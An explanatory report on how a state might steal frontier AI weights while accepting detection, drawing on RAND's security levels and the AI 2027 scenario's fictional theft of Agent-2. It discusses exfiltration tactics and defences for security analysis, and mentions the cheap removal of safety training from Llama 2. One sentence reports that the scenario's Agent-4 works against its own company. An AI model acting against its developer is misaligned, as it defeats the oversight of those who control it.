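# Scenarios in Which a State Steals Frontier AI Weights and Accepts Being Detected

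## Stealing model weights, and what it means to accept detection

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that encode its abilities. A developer stores them in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. This makes the weights of a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best models of its time, an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Some published scenarios of competition between the United States and China describe a thief that expects the victim to notice and steals the weights anyway, whereas most writing on the subject describes one that hopes the theft is never discovered.

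The defences against such a theft are imperfect. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a Financial Times account of security reviews that placed the two leading American developers at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

### Weights, and what a thief needs to use them

A large language model is a neural network. In each layer of the network, a computer multiplies incoming numbers by the weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Before training, the weights and the output are close to random. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In a study of how to protect the files that store the weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier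 models in the terabytes and expected it to grow.

Digital copies are exact, so a stolen copy of the weights is as good as the original. Because the developer still has its own copy, it learns of the theft only if someone notices the intruder, the outgoing traffic, or the model in use elsewhere. Recovering the stolen file would achieve little, because the thief could have duplicated it many times by then.

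The developer loses control over how people use the stolen model. A company can monitor its customers and cut them off only while the model runs on servers the company controls. Training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, so the thief gets it too, but the thief can undo it. Jeffrey Ladish leads Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said the group spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download.

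Theft also saves the cost of making the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and research behind them. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

RAND named only two things that a thief needs to misuse stolen weights: the computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which is the structure that engineers fix before training, such as the number and size of the layers. Without the architecture, the thief wouldn't know how to use the weights. But the architecture is a small amount of information that many employees have to know, and it can leave a company over a network or "in the mind of an engineer". A thief might even work it out from the structure of the weights.

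That short list fits a thief who wants a stolen model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A state that steals weights to catch up in AI needs more. It will want to run thousands of copies at once as programmers and researchers, so its stock of chips limits how much it gains from the theft. It also needs engineers who can make the model run well on those chips, which may differ from the hardware the developer had in mind. In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues about a race to build superhuman AI, the fictional Chinese company struggles to get its stolen model running efficiently. The stolen copy also falls behind as the developer keeps training, unless the thief can improve it with its own staff and chips.

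Algorithmic secrets, unlike weights, are the methods and know-how that go into building a model, such as a better training recipe or the knowledge that an expensive experiment failed. A thief who has them still needs chips and data to train a model. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal such secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no notable AI project of its own. Stealing weights gives the thief a finished model immediately. Weights reveal less about how to build the next model, although a stolen model that is good at AI research can help with that too.

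A case from military aviation gives a feel for the difference. Ladish recounts how China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter and used them in building a similar aircraft. China still had to do the building. Stolen weights are closer to the aircraft than to the plans. (Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, takes neither the weights nor the secrets directly.)

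Weights are also harder than secrets to steal undetected. A training method may fit on a few pages, but terabytes of weights have to cross a network or leave on physical storage. RAND listed file size among the factors that make theft easier to monitor or prevent. A state that has secretly read a developer's research for years may still doubt that it could move the weights without being detected.

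### Why intelligence services prefer to stay hidden

An intelligence service that stays unnoticed inside a company can keep reading its new research. According to RAND, most of the skilled, persistent groups that states run go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes what an intelligence service risks by using its access to a target. The paper calls any means of getting into a particular target a "resource", whether it is an unknown software flaw, an insider or a combination. A resource's *stealth* is the probability that it will still work in the next period, for instance a year later, if the attacker uses it now. Its *persistence* is the probability that it will still work if the attacker holds back.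 The gap between the two is the added risk of losing the resource through use. That gap can be modest for quiet espionage. As a benchmark, the paper cites an average duration of 312 days for attacks through zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor has not yet found. A multi-terabyte transfer that trips an alarm widens the gap, because the victim will investigate and close the route. According to the paper, an attacker should accept that loss only when the present stakes are high enough, and more readily if the resource was likely to expire soon anyway.

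Replacing the tools is expensive. Ladish estimated that developing new zero-day exploits costs millions of dollars. Human agents are harder to replace than software, and an investigation of one insider may expose others.

A state that accepts detection also risks retaliation from the victim's government. Taylor (2025), in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, lists sanctions, expulsions and other hostile diplomatic moves among the consequences that worry intelligence professionals. That worry may be exaggerated, since in most of the 174 exposed operations Taylor examined, the damage to relations between the two countries was minor or negligible. But the study measured only that damage. In a summary for The Strategist, *Not so risky after all* (2025), Taylor names several other costs, including lost intelligence capabilities and danger to the people involved.

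### Four cases of detection

To say that a victim "detected" a theft can mean four quite different things.

The victim may detect the theft in time to stop it, in which case the operation fails. The thief has revealed its route, and any part of the weights file it has copied is usually of little use, because a model needs all its layers to work.

The victim may also find out later, against the thief's hopes. The best-known operation exposed this way was an act of sabotage using Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet masked its own effects, erased itself when it had finished, and went unnoticed for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev think the escape of its code was probably quite unexpected.

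A state accepts detection when, before the theft, its planners expect the victim to notice but they judge the weights to be worth the consequences. They would naturally choose a smash-and-grab theft, which relies on finishing before the victim can respond. The Chinese planners in *AI 2027* reason this way about an operation they may be able to carry out only once. Such thieves give up on staying hidden afterwards, but they still need secrecy while they prepare and a victim who responds too slowly to stop the transfer.

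A state could also take the weights openly by force. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Concealment hardly matters in such an attack. Success depends on whether the victim can resist or destroy the weights in time.

Accepting detection is different from tolerating the ordinary risk of failure, which planners of every spying operation know they face. Axelrod and Iliev observe that the Chinese military's everyday cyber espionage is only moderately stealthy against watchful targets, and that it continues even though victims frequently discover it. This is good evidence that China can tolerate discovery when each loss is small and there are many other targets, but weaker evidence that it would give up its one good route into a leading AI developer for a single theft.

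In the strict sense, a thief accepts detection only if it expects, before acting, to be detected. An outsider cannot always tell afterward what the planners expected. Poznansky (2021), in *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, calls China's hack of Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, indiscriminate. An operation that broad is hard to hide for long, but its breadth alone does not show whether the attackers had given up on secrecy from the start or had misjudged how soon someone would notice.

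### Detection and attribution

Detection means the victim learns that a theft has happened, and attribution means establishing who carried it out. In American intelligence vocabulary, a *clandestine* operation conceals the act, while a *covert* one conceals the actor and may otherwise be in plain view (Pasquale and Johnson, 2019, *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*). This distinction is useful even though weight theft does not exactly fit the legal category of covert action, since the American statute excludes traditional intelligence collection (Congressional Research Service, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). *AI 2027* calls its theft "fast but non-covert", meaning that the thieves do not rely on going unnoticed. In Pasquale and Johnson's terms, such a theft is non-clandestine, and the state behind it could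 still try to hide its part.

Detection and attribution also have different consequences. A victim that detects a theft can close the route and start looking for insiders without knowing who sent them, but it needs a culprit for expulsions and sanctions. Attribution comes in degrees, since a government may be sure in private and say nothing in public. Taylor points out that victims very often deal with exposed operations privately or consciously ignore them. The accused state will almost certainly deny everything. Axelrod and Iliev note that denials of espionage are so routine that they amount to a "polite fiction".

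A thief might therefore expect the victim to notice within hours and identify the culprit within weeks, and still bet that no public accusation will follow. A state that stole frontier weights might avoid public accusation, but it would quickly come under suspicion, because few states could carry out the theft and even fewer have the chips to profit from it.

### Threat models, forecasts and scenarios

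Writing about future thefts takes several forms, which do not all support the same conclusions. A threat model sets out which attackers a defender should prepare for and what they could do. A good one can show that an attack is feasible and what it would take to stop it, but it gives little indication of whether anyone will try. RAND wrote its 2024 report partly to help AI companies update their threat models. The report lists a military takeover of a data centre, but including it was not a prediction that it would happen.

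A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, and what happens later counts for or against it. A scenario follows one possible course of events in detail, so it is good at showing how decisions depend on each other. For example, it can show how a developer's plan to tighten security next year could push a rival to act this year. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, it has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. A theft in a carefully made scenario is evidence that informed people found it plausible, but that is far from showing that it is likely.

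*AI 2027* falls between the two forms. Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and aimed for predictive accuracy, but they describe the result as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they clarified that, when they published, 2027 was the single most likely year they saw for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. They also consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the theft takes place in February 2027.

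The following accounts are RAND's report, *AI 2027* with its security supplement, three other scenarios and warnings about Chinese theft, and official evidence from 2026. All bear on whether a state could steal frontier weights or would want to, but only some describe a state accepting detection in the strict sense.

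## RAND's 2024 report: mostly hidden theft, with open force at the extreme

*AI 2027* grades its fictional company's defences on a scale adapted from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote for RAND in May 2024. The study has no scenario in which the victim detects a Chinese theft. It discusses China through real cases and estimates of the country's hacking strength, such as a remark by the director of the FBI that implied a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers.

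The report is still relevant to thefts in which the state accepts being detected. Its estimates of attackers' capabilities depend partly on what attackers would be willing to risk, and a few of the attack methods it lists are impossible to hide.

### Attackers, defences and scores

The team interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It used these interviews and published cases to compile its list of 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The others are attacks specific to AI software, unusual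 access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribing, blackmailing or planting employees.

The report lists an attack vector if the team found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

RAND then asked how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, from OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity"). Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe what it would take to stop each class.

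| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Some features of the matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: standard commercial security products |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: good practice everywhere, weights only on servers |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has fewer resources but more access) | Up to $1 million | SL3: few people near the weights, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers |
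| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: complete isolation of most copies, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails.

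The classes describe operations, so one country can run operations in more than one class. According to RAND, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities and staff them with people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The same intelligence service could therefore target a developer at either level, depending on how badly its government wanted the weights.

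RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point raises the band by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND gave a 5 to nine of the 38 vectors for OC4 and to 20 for OC5.

Each score is the estimated chance that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, not the chance of stealing a model. The assumed victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence a vector aims to defeat. Most experts commented on only a minority of vectors, and some gave no numbers, so the scores reflect the team's rough judgement of the central opinion. Experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and their views varied widely on physical intrusion and human intelligence, the methods in which a state risks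 the most by being caught.

### Stealth as the default

RAND notes that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign country trying to take the weights "surreptitiously". It says this while warning that a government using its powers against a company on its own soil would find theft much easier than the scores suggest. RAND was not comparing patient theft by a foreign state with hurried theft. The report also excludes planning for the aftermath of a theft, so it does not examine how a developer or a government would respond to discovering one.

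The 38 vectors therefore include no entry for a smash-and-grab theft over the network. Such a theft would combine several ordinary vectors, and the scores include no separate estimate for moving terabytes out of a building after defenders have been alerted.

In discussing physical intrusion, RAND notes that intruders are more likely to be caught than hackers and that courts often punish physical crimes more heavily. But a capable state can anonymously hire local criminals for a simple job, at almost no risk to itself. The victim may then detect the crime without learning who ordered it.

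An armed break-in offers less of this protection. RAND says the attackers may or may not try to stay covert. They need training and resources that often link them to their sponsor, and because the sponsor does not want them arrested, the situation can escalate quickly. The study's example is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which attackers overpowered a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. The case shows that thieves can rob a commercial data centre, but it is weak evidence about a state's chances at a well-guarded AI developer.

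The most extreme attack on the list is a military takeover, which RAND considers available only to states and exceptionally large criminal organisations. RAND expects it to carry an enormous cost and probably to provoke significant retaliation. It gives two examples. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the country's own soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. In Ukraine, a foreign army attacked a nuclear power plant, not a data centre. RAND adds that foreign militaries could start attacking particular AI models too if those models gain strategic importance for national security.

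In ordinary hacking, states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software, which they can then reuse at little extra cost. But RAND points out that each use risks revealing a flaw that would have served in many other operations. Axelrod and Iliev describe the same trade-off. It matters less to a state with many flaws in reserve. RAND stresses that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with fifty. An attacker with fifty could use up several in one conspicuous theft and keep most of its stock.

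China probably has a large supply of unpatched software flaws to exploit. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires researchers to disclose newly found flaws to the state before they tell the company responsible, and it expects the government to learn of most flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them. The risk of losing some of these flaws therefore deters China less than it would most countries. But having more flaws does not help China replace a well-placed insider at a particular AI company.

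### Willingness inside the scores

RAND told its experts to consider three things when estimating an attack vector's chance of success: whether the weakness exists in the victim's systems, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks if the method were necessary to steal the weights. A low score can therefore mean that the method is hard, that the attacker would consider it too risky, or some of both.

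The military takeover is an example. RAND scored it 2 for an OC5 operation, which means a 20 to 40 per cent chance. No vector scores lower for that class, although RAND also calls a takeover "not too difficult" for organisations whose people train to attack much harder targets. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers sent to seize a data centre would get the weights nine times in ten, and that leaders who needed the weights would give the order in one case out of three. The chance of a successful takeover would be 30 per cent, which is a score of 2. If the leaders came to believe that the weights would decide which country leads in AI, they might give the order in three cases out of five. The chance would then rise to 54 per cent and the score to 3, even though the soldiers were no more skilled.

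RAND published only the combined score, so readers cannot tell how the experts divided it. Some may have scored the takeover low because they thought it would be hard. Myanmar's army could drive to its targets, whereas a foreign army would have to reach a data centre deep inside the United States and escape with the weights.

Higher stakes would matter most for methods that a state can carry out but avoids because of the risk. They would change little for the twenty vectors that already score 5 for an OC5 operation. They could also move the whole operation into a higher class, because a government that makes the theft a top priority instead of routine business gives it a larger budget and better people, as well as accepting more risk. An armed break-in scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, and placing a trained candidate in a job at the company scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

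So the scores are a poor guide to what a state would do if it valued the weights much more than the experts imagined in 2024. RAND says the scores estimate feasibility at the time of writing and that some could change substantially.

### Defences against a thief who is not hiding

Much of the protection at SL3 and above is monitoring. For example, software checks for unusual traffic volumes or long connections, and staff review samples of the activity around the weights. An alarm that would seriously hinder a thief who must stay hidden is much less of an obstacle to one who accepts detection.

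Delays and limits work against both hidden and open theft. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, so that an intruder with several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a malicious change overnight. It also recommends limiting how fast data can be uploaded out of the system.

One arrangement RAND describes at SL3 lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but caps their output, for example at one gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and all 50 accounts together would need 20 months. But a thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored less precisely, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.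 RAND therefore advises developers to plan as if the file were at least ten times smaller. On that assumption, the 50 accounts could finish in two months.

The SL4 limit is stricter because it covers every continuous connection and because hardware enforces it, for instance with cables of limited capacity. RAND suggests a total of around 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years and a tenth of the file two years, and a thief could not speed up the transfer. A state would have to stay hidden for years, find a way around the limit, or carry the storage out of the building. A good upload limit therefore removes most of what a state gains by accepting detection when it steals over a network, and open force remains the quick option.

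RAND describes a heated debate over whether developers can work under such limits. Some experts thought the limits were extremely useful and would not significantly hinder legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming that work. The two groups may have had different work in mind. The text that a chatbot sends to its users is tiny compared with a weights file, while researchers who study a model's inner workings often use software that gives them full access to the weights. RAND still included the limits in its recommendations.

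### Whether anything can stop a top-priority operation

The experts disagreed even more about the strongest attackers. At the extremes, some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

A state's willingness to be detected matters most if the truth lies between these positions, with defences good enough to notice a thief but too weak or too slow to stop one. If the optimists are right, a thief on the network fails even if it doesn't mind being seen. If the pessimists are right, a patient state can probably take the weights unnoticed, and would accept detection only to save time.

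RAND cautiously defined SL5 as the level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and concluded in 2024 that it was "currently not possible". No developer at that time could therefore credibly promise to keep its weights from a leading state that had made them a top priority. RAND had left out any measure that required new scientific research, but some of the remaining ones did not yet exist as products. The most important of these was a tamper-proof device that would run a model without releasing its weights. RAND expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place, and that some of the work could take years.

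RAND has since worked on closing that gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. One-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system would keep the weights inside, but connectivity would be limited and operators could not freely change the software. The design is a more definite route to SL5 than the 2024 study could offer, though it would protect weights only once a developer built it. In a separate study of how to get developers to adopt strong security, RAND looked to the rules that govern the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

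### Stealing methods instead of weights

A state can also try to steal the algorithmic methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, which it calls insights. It draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, which involved 20 experts. It keeps the five classes of attacker and lists 44 attack vectors, including the armed break-in and the military takeover. Six of the vectors are new, and most of those exist because an insight can be small enough to pass on in conversation or read off a screen. For example, an attacker might coax it out of an employee or learn it from someone who has left the company.

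Five insight security levels add to the protection the weights already need. Their main principle is to divide the research so that as few people as possible know all of it. The team calls the 2024 levels weight security levels (WSLs). *AI 2027* uses the same abbreviation for its adapted scale, so "WSL3" can mean two different things. The new feasibility scores are not directly comparable with the old ones because the experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which the team converted to a scale from 1 to 5.

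The experts again disagreed about physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced measures were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of operations that the others don't, but their profession may also incline them to expect such operations.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that several attack vectors are feasible even for amateurs, mainly because defenders are careless. The experts at the workshop ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. It can be gathered through conversation, which network alarms don't detect.

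A state also has some reason to avoid a conspicuous theft of weights, because detection might end its hidden access to its rival's research, which may be worth more than the weights. The team regards some insights as strategically more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model, because a thief able to apply a stolen method can use it to improve one generation of models after another. A stolen model can fall behind quickly, since the team notes that better algorithms have been tripling the effective computing power behind AI each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold annually. The combined increase is more than tenfold a year.

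That loss may be smaller than it seems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. An investigation can also do little about what former employees remember.

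## AI 2027: China steals Agent-2

*AI 2027*, which the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional scenario in which a state decides to steal a model's weights. Its two main companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, are invented, and each stands for whichever real company leads its country in AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers copy the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, and OpenBrain notices the same morning. China's leaders had expected for more than half a year that a theft would be detected.

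Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million in a scenario he wrote in 2021. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, wrote the supplement on security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending they discarded the draft and started over. They drew on the roughly 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work.

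The team's experience is in AI and forecasting. Their short biographies mention no work on Chinese politics or intelligence, and in 2026 they wrote that they "aren't China experts". Their figures for models and chips therefore deserve more weight than their account of how China's leaders would reason about getting caught.

### Agent-1 now, or a better model later

The plot depends on the "AI R&D progress multiplier," which is how many times faster a developer's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. In early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 has a multiplier of 1.5, so a week of research with Agent-1 achieves as much as a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithmic improvements, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI help does not speed up.

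OpenBrain's executives see that theft has become a more serious threat. A year earlier, the worst they had to fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets. Now, if China stole Agent-1, it could do its research nearly 50 per cent faster. But OpenBrain's security is still typical of a technology company with 3,000 people, level 2 on RAND's scale. According to a note in the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, about 5 per cent of its staff work on security and are very good at it, but the company mostly stops them from adopting any policy that could slow down research.

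In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, equivalent to 3 million H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2024) and twice as much as a year before. Of the 1.5 million it gained that year, 800,000 come from Chinese-made Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The Chinese leader, who had distrusted software companies, now commits the country to catching up. The government starts to nationalise AI research, makes the companies share their findings, and builds a huge data centre for DeepCent beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The joint project soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the Tianwan site.

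Even so, China is falling behind on algorithms, because OpenBrain's better model speeds up research on its next model more than DeepCent's does. Stealing the weights would immediately give DeepCent the same help, so Chinese intelligence agencies put more effort into a plan to steal them. The agencies already steal algorithmic secrets from American companies all the time. The weights are much harder to steal, and OpenBrain has meanwhile raised its security to level 3.

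The agencies think they can steal the weights with the help of their spies, but perhaps only once. They expect that OpenBrain "will detect the theft, increase security, and they may not get another chance". The leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will become too strong for them to breach.

AI 2027 never shows China's intelligence agencies deciding whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, but they have not acted by January 2027. By then, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and Agent-2 can triple it. Algorithms account for only half of AI progress, so tripling the pace of algorithmic research makes overall progress about twice as fast. The Agent-1 of early 2026 made it about a quarter faster.

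These figures overstate what a thief would gain because they compare research using the model with research using no AI, and DeepCent has its own models. If DeepCent's best model in February 2027 had a multiplier of 1.5, for example, Agent-2 would double the pace of DeepCent's algorithmic research rather than triple it. The early version of Agent-1 would add nothing by that date, although it would have helped in the preceding months.

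China's decision to wait succeeds in the story only because OpenBrain's security stays at level 3 throughout. China's leaders could not have known in mid-2026 that it would. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and put too little effort into infiltrating the right places.

### Under two hours

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. Only about 200 of its people and 50 government officials know what the model can do, apart from the Chinese spies in the project. Many of the spies are unwilling, for example because the state can threaten their families in China.

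In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. Officials care most about its hacking ability. It is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second place among the administration's priorities. The President's advisers talk him out of nationalising the company, and he settles for adding security requirements to its defence contract. These come too late, because China's leaders have recognised Agent-2's importance and ordered the theft. AI 2027 doesn't give the coming security requirements as a motive, though China has spies close to the project and its leaders might well have heard about them.

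According to an explanatory box, the thieves copy Agent-2's weights, which take up about 3 terabytes, in some 25 parts of roughly 100 gigabytes. Each part takes about two minutes to leave the data centre, so all 25 would be out in less than an hour even if sent one after another. The active operation, from the first compromised server to the last part, takes less than two hours.

AI 2027 calls the operation a series of "small smash and grab thefts". Each part of the weights takes two minutes to steal, so the thieves need only a short head start. An alarm helps OpenBrain only if a person or an automatic system cuts the connection before the last part has left. In the story, the warning goes to the company's leaders and then to the White House, and relaying it can easily take longer than two minutes.

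*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) adapts RAND's security levels to measure defences against this kind of theft. A company reaches a given weights security level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking the weights in under two months. The two-hour theft is about 700 times faster than that, but OpenBrain is only at level 3, so a successful theft by a leading intelligence service is consistent with Dean's definition.

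The speed of the theft is harder to reconcile with Dean's account of how a company gets to level 3. He writes that the main challenge is restricting the high-bandwidth connections that lead out of its data centres. OpenBrain has supposedly done this by mid-2026, yet 3 terabytes can leave within minutes in February 2027, and the company shuts down most of its external connections only after the theft. OpenBrain seems to have received the level 3 label without these restrictions, which would have mattered most. The upload limit that RAND suggests for level 4 would have ruled out a theft this fast.

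### What happens afterwards

Early in the morning, a copy of Agent-1 that OpenBrain uses to watch its network traffic flags an unusual transfer. The company's leaders tell the White House, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable.

The government's first concern is to prevent another theft, so it adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. Closing every high-bandwidth connection would be simplest, but the data centres that train the model have to exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain keeps those links and adds more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. In Dean's timeline, OpenBrain moves to security level 4 in response to the theft. He expects going from level 3 to level 5 to take about a year, even if the government makes it a top priority.

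The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By now 40 per cent of China's AI computing power, equivalent to 2 million H100s, is at the Tianwan site, which is cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The February chapter mentions no sanctions, expulsions or public accusation, which is a mild response to the loss of America's most important AI model. Washington tightens its restrictions on chip exports in August, but by then it is alarmed more by the speed of AI progress than by the theft.

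DeepCent meanwhile struggles to run Agent-2 efficiently. It has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over several kinds of chips that are worse on average, and its software is slower and fails more often. AI 2027 presents efficiency as mostly a matter of effort and testing, which Agent-2 itself can provide. Within about a month, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

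DeepCent loses ground during that month. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously and updates its weights every day, so the stolen copy is out of date almost at once. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a better model that automates coding completely and has a multiplier of 4, before DeepCent can make full use of the one it stole.

The theft still helps China a great deal. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind instead of six. It has trained Agent-2 further, and its AIs now have a multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for the American ones. It is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. Some Chinese officials propose trying to steal weights again, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Others want action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips come from. OpenBrain's weights are better guarded after the theft, so DeepCent has to train its own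 models from then on.

China also keeps some of its secret access. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, goes on reporting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets until August, when wiretaps on employees expose the spy. Beijing learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 from this source. Dean estimates that about 0.5 per cent of American employees with privileged access are compromised at first, rising to a peak of 1 per cent in 2026, and he compares this rate with that of spies in the Manhattan Project. It is therefore plausible that one spy among a few hundred employees would go undetected, but China is lucky that one does. If the February investigation into the theft had caught every spy, China would have lost its view of OpenBrain's research just as that research was speeding up.

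The shorter gap also affects American decisions. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and they want to stop using the model. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. This argument would have been weaker if OpenBrain had a six-month lead. The scenario's two endings diverge at this decision.

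### When OpenBrain notices

AI 2027 gives three slightly inconsistent accounts of how the theft is discovered. In the main story, the traffic monitor raises the alarm the same morning. In the explanatory box, the thieves either fool OpenBrain's live monitoring or switch it off. In the supplement, Dean expects the US government to find out "within a month".

The two accounts of detection can be reconciled, since the same morning is within a month and one monitoring system can catch what another missed. Oddly, the thieves go to some trouble to avoid notice in a "non-covert" operation, probably because they want to stay hidden for two hours and do not much care whether they are detected after that.

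The only evidence of what China's leaders expected is the passage about mid-2026, which states explicitly that OpenBrain would notice the theft. On that evidence, China accepts being detected in all three versions.

The risk China's leaders accept depends on how soon they expect the theft to be discovered. If they expect an alarm within hours, they have to be ready for retaliation before DeepCent gets the stolen model working, which makes a hardened site like Tianwan close to a requirement. If they expect the American government to find out after a month, Agent-2 could be running well before Washington considers a response. A cautious leadership might approve the theft if it expected a month's delay but refuse if it expected an alarm within hours. AI 2027 describes the harder case for China, because the White House learns of the theft almost immediately.

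The thieves also try to disguise where the data is going, apparently to keep some doubt about who is responsible. They fail, and the President retaliates against DeepCent that same month. The story never explains how the Americans concluded that the thief was China, one of the few plausible suspects.

### China has not centralised its AI work

The fictional theft is still two months away, but some of the conditions for it should already be visible. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the story's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", against events and concluded that the change it describes had not yet happened. It reasoned that people would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a top priority. The lack of such news is weak evidence against secret plans but decent evidence against a reorganisation on that scale, which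 would involve thousands of researchers and most of the country's new chips.

Later American documents also describe Chinese AI developers as separate companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, names six: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew what these companies were doing, which is far less than running them as one project.

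In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the release of open-weight models, which anyone may download, as a deliberate Chinese strategy supported by state policy and capital. This strategy is very different from the sealed-off national project in the story, but openness alone doesn't count against the scenario. Dean had predicted that Chinese developers would keep little secret until they caught up with the Americans, because a follower gains more from sharing than it loses.

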